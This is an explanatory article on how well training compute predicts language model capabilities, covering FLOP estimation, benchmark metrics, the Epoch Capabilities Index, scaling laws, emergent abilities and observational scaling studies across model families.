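# How well training compute predicts what AI models can do

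## What training compute is and how capability is scored

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A figure such as 10^25 FLOP is the total for the whole of training, whereas chip speeds are given in FLOP per second. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, calls training compute "a useful proxy" for what models can do. How useful it is depends on what counts as capability and which models are being compared.

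Lawmakers already use training compute as a proxy for capability. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP (European Commission). The resulting duties apply from August 2025, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*). Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A compute threshold applies whether or not anyone has tested the model, so lawmakers who use one are assuming some link between compute and capability.

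### Counting the operations

Developers train a language model in two main stages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024) describes pre-training as training at massive scale on a simple task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Post-training, which covers all later training, teaches the model to follow instructions, fits its answers to human preferences and improves particular skills such as coding. Most public compute figures cover only pre-training. Epoch AI's guide to its counting rules, *Estimation*, puts fine-tuning in a separate column. California's legal count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

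For pre-training there is a simple rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The six comes from two passes through the model. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the training program calculates how the error would change with each parameter. It also does this for each intermediate value, because earlier layers need the result for their own calculations. Each of these two calculations takes as much compute as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a technical guide, derives the same total from the matrix multiplications.

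Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the Llama Team's paper, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as Meta reports. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. These matches are weaker evidence for the rule than they look, because developers probably use it to calculate many published totals. The rule also omits some computation, notably the part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the text.

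When a developer doesn't publish a model's parameter count (N) or number of training tokens (D), Epoch AI can estimate training compute by multiplying the total chip-time by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that speed the run achieved, typically 30–50%. Public compute figures for such models can be off by a large factor.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of parameters active for each token, because the model sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of parameters, called "experts". *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large at 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion, with 17 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10^25, about thirty times too much, and would wrongly put the model above the European threshold. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary "dense" model in the same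 table, has 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so it took more compute than Trinity Large despite having a fiftieth of the total parameters.

Models trained with the same amount of compute can also differ greatly in size and training data. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, but both used about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

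### Benchmark scores, log-odds and R²

The most common capability score is the percentage of correct answers on a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark. Many benchmarks are multiple choice, so guessing earns some marks. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has four options per question and therefore a chance level of 25%. The Llama Team reports GPQA scores of 32.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 51.1% for the 405B model. Rescaling with (score − chance) / (1 − chance) sets the chance level to zero and changes these scores to 10% and 35%. The larger model's score is about one and a half times the smaller model's before rescaling and more than three times after. Tests that require a written answer, such as working code, have a chance level near zero.

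Scores also depend on how the test is given. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, the Llama Team reported 89.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 89.1% for GPT-4o and 87.3% for Llama 3.1 405B when the prompt contained five solved examples. When the prompt had no examples and the models could reason step by step, GPT-4o scored 88.7%, Llama 88.6% and Claude 88.3%, which put Claude last instead of first. A gap of a point or two on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence for ranking models.

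Percentage scores also bunch up near the top, so researchers often convert a score p, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3. Each step multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 2.7. The same steps are 23, 15 and 7 percentage points, shrinking because each one starts with fewer wrong answers left to correct. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the same series of percentages and warns that equal steps in log-odds need not be equal amounts of ability either.

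The Llama 3.1 models are a small worked example, scored here on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The compute figures use the 6ND rule, with about 15 trillion training tokens for the two smaller models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU-Pro score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 48.3% | −0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 66.4% | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 73.3% | 1.01 |

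The first step up adds 19 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, and the second adds 9. In log-odds, the gains are 0.80 and 0.42. The gain roughly halves on either scale, so the bunching of scores near the top explains little of this slowdown.

R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a fitted model accounts for, from 0 to 1. A straight line fitted to the three log-odds values, plotted against the logarithm of compute, rises by 0.63 for every tenfold increase in compute. The squared distances of the three values from their average add up to 0.610, and their squared distances from the line add up to 0.017, so R² is 1 − 0.017/0.610, or 0.97. This is close to meaningless with only three models, because a line passes close to almost any three points that rise in order. A high R² is informative only when the line is fitted to dozens of models.

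### Composite indices

Epoch AI estimates that single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes between them. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a test whose questions are all about equally hard separates models well only near that level of difficulty. Benchmarks that seem to measure the same skill can also rank models differently. The Llama Team ran two tests of tool use, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the top score on one (BFCL, 90.2%) but scored below Llama 3.1 70B on the other (Nexus, 45.7% against 56.7%).

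The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is an attempt to get around this. It combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and uses the models that took several of the same tests to work out which tests are harder. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, every model gets a capability value, and every benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The formula amounts to:

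log-odds of the expected score = slope × (capability − difficulty)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope sets how fast scores rise around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on the steeper one, ARC-AGI (visual puzzles), and from 39% to 59% on the shallower one, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks). On any one benchmark, equal steps in ECI add equal amounts to the log-odds of the expected score, but not equal numbers of percentage points.

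The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI calculates the index from benchmark scores alone, without using compute or release dates, so a study that compares ECI with training compute is not circular. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's score at 126, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, both from 2026, score 162.5 and 161.7 with intervals about six points wide, so it is unclear which should rank higher.

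The index assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, concedes that this is "of course not the case" but defends the assumption for its simplicity. The LessWrong post *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rebuilt the index to allow more than one dimension and found four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which inflates the index, and that a specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field.

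### Agent tests and dangerous-capability evaluations

A question-and-answer benchmark scores one reply at a time. In an agent test, evaluators give the model a task and tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and let it take many steps. They then check the outcome, such as whether the program runs or whether the model found the hidden file. The score depends partly on the software that connects the model to its tools and on how many attempts and how much computing time the evaluators allow. Training compute doesn't include any of these factors.

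The evaluation organisation METR sums up such tests with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task. Unlike ECI, the time horizon has a natural unit and can double indefinitely. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched.

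Dangerous-capability evaluations test skills that could help someone cause severe harm, such as work with pathogens, cyberattacks or mass persuasion. Some are question sets or agent tasks like those above. Others are trials with people that measure how much a conversation with a model shifts their opinions, or whether novices do better at a laboratory task with a model's help. A model that refuses to answer gets a low score even if it has the skill. A general index may be a poor substitute for these tests because of how it treats specialised models.

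### Three questions that people run together

"Does compute predict capability?" can mean at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

One question is whether more compute improves the results of a single recipe, meaning the same data, design and training methods at different model sizes. The Llama 3.1 family is a fair illustration. In the Llama Team's main comparison, the 405B model beats the 70B model and the 70B model beats the 8B model on 15 of the 16 benchmark rows. On the remaining row, a test of finding facts in a long text, all three score between 97.5% and 98.8%. Even this family is not a clean experiment, because the Llama Team used the largest model to improve the smaller ones during post-training.

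Whether compute ranks models from different developers is a separate question. Their data, designs and post-training differ, and any of these can raise or lower a score at the same compute. Epoch AI considers benchmark performance less predictable from compute across developers, though still correlated with it. The legal triggers depend mostly on this comparison across developers, because they apply the same compute threshold to every developer's models.

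It is hardest to predict from compute how the leading models of a single year will rank, because these models tend to use similar amounts of it. Kumar and Manning report that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and only two were above 10^26, so nearly all of the group fell within one factor of ten. A narrow range lowers R² even if nothing else changes. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds 0.63 to the log-odds, as in the Llama example, and that differences in recipe scatter models around the line with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure). If the base-10 logarithm of the models' compute has a standard deviation of 1, R² is 0.82. If that standard deviation is 0.2, the same line and scatter give an R² of 0.15. A study can therefore find a strong correlation across many years of models even though compute does little to predict which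 of this year's leaders is ahead.

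## What controlled scaling experiments predict

In a controlled scaling experiment, researchers train many models with one recipe and vary only the number of parameters and the amount of text. From these experiments, they can predict training loss much better than they can predict benchmark scores. Training loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. An average loss of 2.84 corresponds to a typical probability of about 6%, and 2.25 to about 11%. Researchers normally measure loss on text they kept out of training.

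### Laws for the loss

Kaplan and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls predictably over many orders of magnitude of scale. The formula that most researchers now use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as before. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) to the measured losses of their models, more than 400 of them according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

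*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives constants for C4, a corpus of web text: E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and α = β = 0.353. These constants can illustrate the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla, which took about the same compute, although neither model was trained on C4. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the parameter term is 0.048, the data term is 0.133 and the predicted loss is 2.05. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the terms are 0.078 and 0.077 and the predicted loss is 2.02. When α and β are equal, a fixed compute budget gives the lowest predicted loss when the two terms are equal, as they almost exactly are for Chinchilla.

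If developers split the compute budget optimally, the reducible loss (the part above E) shrinks in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the C4 constants, the exponent is −0.176, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss.

Loss is this regular partly because a controlled experiment uses the same text quality, model design and method of splitting text into tokens throughout. All three affect loss, but because they don't change, the five constants include their effects. Loss is also an average over a huge number of predictions, so chance variation in any one of them hardly affects it. These facts help explain why the points lie so close to the curve, but not why the curve is a power law.

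The constants in a scaling law don't carry over from one training recipe to another. Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply about 20 training tokens per parameter. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's experiments pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for its flagship model's compute budget, or about 41 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, and GPT-3 and Gopher had fewer than two tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the disagreement with Hoffmann and colleagues to Kaplan and colleagues' reliance on the early stages of training runs. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead cites Porian and colleagues, who traced the disagreement to details such as how to count parameters and whether to tune hyperparameters (settings chosen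 before training, such as the learning rate) at every model size.

Tuning matters a lot in small experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only four hyperparameter settings per size, no law was visible. With 64 settings a rough one appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. So "the same recipe" has to mean one that is equally well tuned at each size, which is stricter than using the same code and data.

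Even a scaling law that fits well becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested Hoffmann and colleagues' formula on runs with more compute than those used to fit it, and the errors grew as the gap in compute widened. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) fitted power laws to models trained with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, and every point was within 0.5% of the curve. At 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the loss was about 1.1% higher than the laws predicted. For their autoregressive model, the fitted curve predicted that loss at about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP, so the error was equivalent to losing roughly a sixth of the compute. Wang and colleagues had left out the constant E. Adding it removed most of the error, but they couldn't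 determine its value from the smaller runs.

The best-known long-range forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's final loss on a private body of code. It made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using partial results. The report describes the accuracy as high but gives no error figure.

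### From loss to scores

Developers often forecast a benchmark score in two steps. They first predict loss from compute, frequently the loss on the benchmark's correct answers instead of on general text. They then fit a second curve from loss to score, usually an S-shaped one because scores level off at chance and at 100%.

The Llama Team used this method for ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science. It pre-trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using up to 10^22 FLOP per model, and found the best model size for each amount of compute. From these models it fitted a line relating compute to loss on the correct answers and an S-curve relating that loss to accuracy. Training the flagship model, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of these experiments. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the forecast for the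 flagship was only slightly too low, but doesn't give the size of the error.

This result was fairly easy to predict. The Llama Team also used its older Llama 2 models to fit the S-curve. These were trained with more compute than the small experimental models, so the upper part of the curve wasn't fitted to weak models alone. The flagship scored 96.9% after post-training, and an S-curve is nearly flat at that level, so even a sizeable error in the predicted loss would have changed the predicted accuracy very little.

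OpenAI took a shorter route for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and predicted results directly from compute. Instead of the usual score it used the average logarithm of the pass rate, meaning the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here α and k are fitted constants. The logarithm makes progress visible long before the ordinary score changes. If a small model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a larger one once in 100, both would almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but the larger model's pass rate is ten times higher.

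Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its performance based on models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report plots only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI states that its predictions for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate, but that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. For anyone who wants advance warning of a new ability, leaving out the hardest problems matters more than the error on the easiest ones. The method needs at least one success to estimate a pass rate, so it can't cover problems that the small models never solve.

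*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extended the approach to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and to pass rates over several attempts, which count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. The number of attempts changed how predictable the results were. Within the measured range, using parameters and tokens as separate inputs gave a tighter fit than using total compute, whatever the number of attempts. Total compute therefore leaves out some useful information even when the training recipe stays the same.

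### How often scores follow a simple law

Developers choose which forecasts to publish, so a few successes don't show how often the method works. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined all 46 tasks in an earlier set of scaling experiments and found a close fit to a simple law on 18 of them, or 39%.

They plotted each model's loss against its score on a task. A task counted as predictable if the points lay close to a straight line after a transformation of the loss, for example:

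score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the plots by shape without a numerical cut-off, so another team might count a few more or fewer than 18. On some of the other 28 tasks, scores fell or changed direction as models improved. Others were too noisy to fit or had no trend. On "breakthrough" tasks, scores rose suddenly, and an S-curve described them better. Models did get better at those tasks, so 39% is the share of tasks that are easy to extrapolate, not the share that improve with scale. The figure also covers only the step from loss to score, because the plots don't include compute.

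The experiments were also small. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) used their results to predict the scores of a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens. Training that model takes about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the European threshold. Some of the tests were short, including a set of law-school admission questions with 230 items and another reasoning test with 103. A model guessing among four options would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points on the first and 4 on the second. Some trends may be missing because of noise, or because the tasks were too hard for every model in the set.

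Lourie, Hu and Cho used a reading-comprehension test called CoQA to compare models trained on two web-based corpora, C4 and RedPajama. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when it was measured on computer code. The models and their test scores were the same in both comparisons, and only the text used to measure loss had changed.

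Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared results on ten tasks found in both Gadre and colleagues' experiments and a separate set by Magnusson and colleagues. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one set and followed a clean scaling law in the other. The two teams used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, scores showed a trend in Gadre and colleagues' data but none in Magnusson and colleagues'. Lourie, Hu and Cho attribute the missing trend to the narrow range of losses in Magnusson and colleagues' data.

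Gadre and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion from the same experiments. The main difference is that Lourie, Hu and Cho judged each of the 46 tasks separately, whereas Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error over 17 tasks and the error on a few individual tasks. They also added a run with 1.4 billion parameters to the fit because it improved the predictions.

In Wang and colleagues' data, the ordinary language model's average score over eight benchmarks rose at every step in compute, from 36.5% to 37.6%, 40.5%, 41.8% and 44.5%, even though scores on four of the benchmarks dipped at least once. The gains also varied widely. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, rose by 11 points, and SIQA, which covers social situations, rose by barely one. An average can therefore support a reasonable claim about general ability while giving little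 guidance on a particular skill.

Wang and colleagues had also chosen those eight benchmarks from a list of eleven. They tested ten kinds of model at five compute budgets and kept the benchmarks on which scores rose by much more than the standard error. BoolQ scores fell as compute increased. On WinoGrande, where the model works out what an ambiguous word refers to, accuracy was 50.8% at the largest budget in this test, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores rose on COPA, a test of cause and effect, but it has only 100 questions and its standard error was 4.8 points. Dropping these three made sense because the study's purpose was to compare model designs, but it means the final average makes scores appear to respond to compute more consistently than they did across all eleven benchmarks.

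### Sudden improvements and the choice of metric

On some tasks, performance stays flat over a wide range of model sizes and then improves abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei and colleagues, made such cases well known. If small models all score near chance, a developer can't use their scores to predict the model size at which improvement will begin.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that strict scoring rules can create these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a mark only if all ten are right, and errors are independent. As accuracy per token rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 98%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 82%. The model improves steadily, but the share of fully correct answers stays near zero until per-token accuracy is already high. OpenAI's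 use of log pass rates addresses a similar problem.

The reply shows that a score can jump without a sudden change in the model. The harsh score still matters, because a program with one wrong token in ten probably won't run, and a user who needs working programs cares about the 35% rather than the 90%. A smoother measure helps with forecasting only if the forecaster also knows how it translates into the outcome that matters.

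*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice accuracy to the probability that models place on wrong answers. A model gets a question right when it gives the correct option a higher probability than every other option. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 4% to 8%, but raises that of the most probable wrong option from 3% to 9%. The loss on the correct answer improves, but the model now gets the question wrong. To predict accuracy, a forecaster must also predict the probabilities of the wrong options on each question.

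Some jumps also remain after researchers change the metric. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite work by Zhao and colleagues, who call certain improvements "stubbornly emergent". On WinoGrande, Wang and colleagues' models still scored at chance level at 10^20 FLOP, yet GPT-4 scored 87.5% in OpenAI's report, though with five worked examples in the prompt. On Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out, OpenAI's earlier models did worse as they got larger. GPT-4 reversed that decline, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

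### When loss tracks capability

Despite the irregular curves, two models with the same loss may still have about the same abilities, even if nobody can predict what those abilities will be. Lourie, Cho and colleagues adopt this view based on a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that the relationship between loss and capability held across changes in model size, design, hyperparameters and even tokenizer, as long as the training data stayed the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues mostly assume this result, but they also checked it on two versions of the standard model design. On several easy tasks, the scores of both versions fell on the same curve when plotted against loss. The models were very small, so the check provides little evidence about harder skills.

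Wang and colleagues offer a tougher comparison, because their model types differ more and were all trained on the same corpus. An ordinary language model predicts text one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion language model fills in hidden tokens and can do several at once. At 10^20 FLOP, the diffusion types needed between 3 and 12.8 times as much compute as the ordinary type to reach the same loss. Compute alone would therefore rank these models badly. Loss ranked them better, since at the three largest compute budgets, the five types that Wang and colleagues plotted were in the same order by loss as by average benchmark score.

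The order matched better than the scores themselves. At 10^20 FLOP, the diffusion type with the highest loss (about 2.78) averaged 40.9% on the eight benchmarks. The ordinary model had a slightly lower loss of 2.74 at 10^19 FLOP but averaged only 37.6%. The difference looks too large to be sampling noise, although Wang and colleagues trained each model only once. A likely reason is that the two losses aren't quite the same quantity, because they measured the diffusion models' loss in the order those models choose to fill in tokens and the ordinary model's loss from left to right.

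Lourie, Cho and colleagues warn that even this looser link breaks when the training data changes. Models from different developers are rarely trained on the same data.

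## How compute and scores correlate across model families

Most evidence on how compute relates to scores across developers comes from observational studies. Researchers collect models that developers have already released, estimate each one's training compute, gather its benchmark scores and fit a curve of score against the logarithm of compute. People actually use these models, which together span more compute than most research teams could afford. Legal thresholds also rely on this comparison across developers.

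Comparisons across model families don't isolate the effect of compute, because developers change their training recipes (data, model designs and post-training) at the same time as they increase compute. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a score, that better recipes add 3 points a year, and that new models use ten times as much compute every two years. A plot of these models would show a gain of 16 points per tenfold increase in compute, although 6 of those points would come from better recipes. The bias in real samples is in the same direction but smaller, because developers also release small models every year. It is tolerable for predicting the score of next year's largest model, as long as recipes and compute keep improving together, but it is a serious problem for estimating the effect of compute alone.

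An early study, David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), found that scores follow a roughly S-shaped curve as compute grows and are "moderately predictable" from it, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Forecasts are especially hard before models reach the steep part of the curve.

Suppose two S-curves predict scores on a multiple-choice test with a chance level of 25%, and they are identical except that one has its midpoint at 10^25 FLOP and the other at 10^26. With a fairly typical steepness (2 units of log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, after rescaling for chance), the curves predict scores of 26.3% and 25.2% at 10^23 FLOP. If the test has 200 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, which is too large to tell which curve is right. At 10^25 FLOP, the curves predict 62% and 34%.

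### From benchmark scores to general capability

Owen put models from different families on one compute curve, even though some families may perform better than others with the same compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses a method that accounts for these differences. It covers 77 base models from 21 families, including general-purpose models such as Llama 2, multilingual ones such as BLOOM and coding models such as StarCoder. Where parameter and token counts were available, the paper calculates compute with the 6ND rule, giving values from about 1.3 × 10^20 to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It also compiles scores on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and understanding of several languages.

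Ruan and colleagues first apply principal component analysis to the scores alone. This finds the weighted sum of the eight scores on which the models differ most, then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. The first is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, which they interpret as general capability. The second gives most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third to programming. Ruan and colleagues cite similar results from other teams, including work by Ilić in which one factor explains 85% of performance on two leaderboards.

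These percentages depend partly on the choice of benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues didn't rescale the scores first, so a benchmark on which models' scores differ widely counts for more than one on which they are similar.

Compute comes in at the second step. Within each family, they fit a straight line:

capability = θ × log(C) + ν

Here θ is how much capability a family gains as compute grows, and ν sets the height of its line. Both can differ between families. For the first component, R² is above 0.9 in each family with a consistent training recipe and comparable compute figures. The lines also fit the second and third components, though less closely.

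The sample averages fewer than four models per family, so a correlation above 0.9 is weaker evidence than it would be with more models. The same pattern appearing across families, including those with unusual training data, is more persuasive.

### Why a tight fit within families can be loose across them

If θ and ν vary, each family can lie on its own straight line even though the points from all families together are widely scattered. MMLU scores from Ruan and colleagues' data show this pattern. A straight line of score against log compute has an R² of 0.99 for the seven Qwen1.5 models and 0.92 for the four CodeLlama models. One line through all eleven models has an R² of only 0.40, because the CodeLlama line is about 24 points below the Qwen1.5 line at 3 × 10^23 FLOP. This is an extreme pair, since MMLU tests academic subjects and CodeLlama models specialise in programming.

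The same data include several models with close to 10^23 FLOP. The six below differ in compute by a factor of only about 1.5.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU (academic subjects) | HellaSwag (common sense) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 7.1 × 10^22 | 27.0% | 76.3% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 43.8% | 77.7% | 12.8% |
| StarCoderBase | 9.3 × 10^22 | 32.1% | 47.2% | 34.1% |
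| Qwen-7B | 1.0 × 10^23 | 59.8% | 78.5% | 31.7% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 1.1 × 10^23 | 31.1% | 60.8% | 33.5% |
| Yi-6B | 1.1 × 10^23 | 64.1% | 76.6% | 15.9% |

OPT-66B scores barely above the 25% chance level on MMLU, while Yi-6B scores 64%. Yi-6B solves less than half as many HumanEval problems as StarCoderBase. But the four general-purpose models are within about two points of each other on HellaSwag. How much scores vary at a given level of compute therefore depends heavily on the skill being tested, and no single ranking of these six models fits all three tests.

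Ruan and colleagues put families on a common scale by asking how much compute a reference family would need to match a given model:

log(equivalent compute) = (capability − ν of the reference family) / θ of the reference family

Models from different families can be compared by estimating how much Llama 2 training compute would produce the same score. A rough estimate based on MMLU alone uses a line through Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B, which score 43.8% and 69.8% with a tenfold difference in compute. On that line, Yi-6B's score corresponds to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP and CodeLlama-7B's to about 2.7 × 10^22. These estimates differ by a factor of about 18, although the two models used almost the same amount of compute. Estimates based on coding scores would put CodeLlama-7B ahead.

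Some of the scatter comes from computation that the compute figure leaves out. Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, matches Llama 2 7B on MMLU with about a seventieth of the compute. Ruan and colleagues think this is probably because the Phi developers used other models to generate training text, and the 6ND rule doesn't count that computation. In their plot of general capability against compute, most models outside the Phi family follow a clear trend. Pooling families weakens the relationship but doesn't remove it, at least when compute varies by a factor of tens of thousands and capability is measured as an average over many tests.

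### Predicting from other benchmarks

In tests by Ruan and colleagues, three components of benchmark scores predicted model performance much more accurately than training compute did, and parameter counts were the least accurate. The researchers fitted their curves to the 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the results of the 30 larger ones. They chose tasks on which earlier work had reported sudden improvements, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter because too many of the smaller models had already mastered them. When they moved the dividing line between weak and strong models, the components had a lower overall error than compute in 7 of 8 set-ups.

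They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts held up well on the tasks with sudden improvements. They were somewhat off on school mathematics when the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, but still better than forecasts based on compute.

Training compute predicted scores best on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Compute alone gave reasonable predictions when Ruan and colleagues averaged the scores over all the tasks. They suggest that averaging cancelled out much of the noise in individual tasks. In their controlled experiments, Gadre and colleagues also found average scores more predictable than scores on individual tasks.

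Benchmark scores probably predict other benchmark scores better than compute does because they already reflect the quality of a model's data and design. But developers can estimate compute before training a model, and can measure its scores only afterward. Scores can also be misleading if test questions have leaked into the training data, which Ruan and colleagues list as a limitation of their own analysis.

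### How many points a tenfold increase buys

Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) estimates how scores rise with compute on two harder benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA's science questions, and MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP do little or no better than chance. Above that level, scores rise by around 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, they rise by around 17 points per tenfold increase, but the trend is much noisier. On both tests, recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 score higher than older models trained with the same compute.

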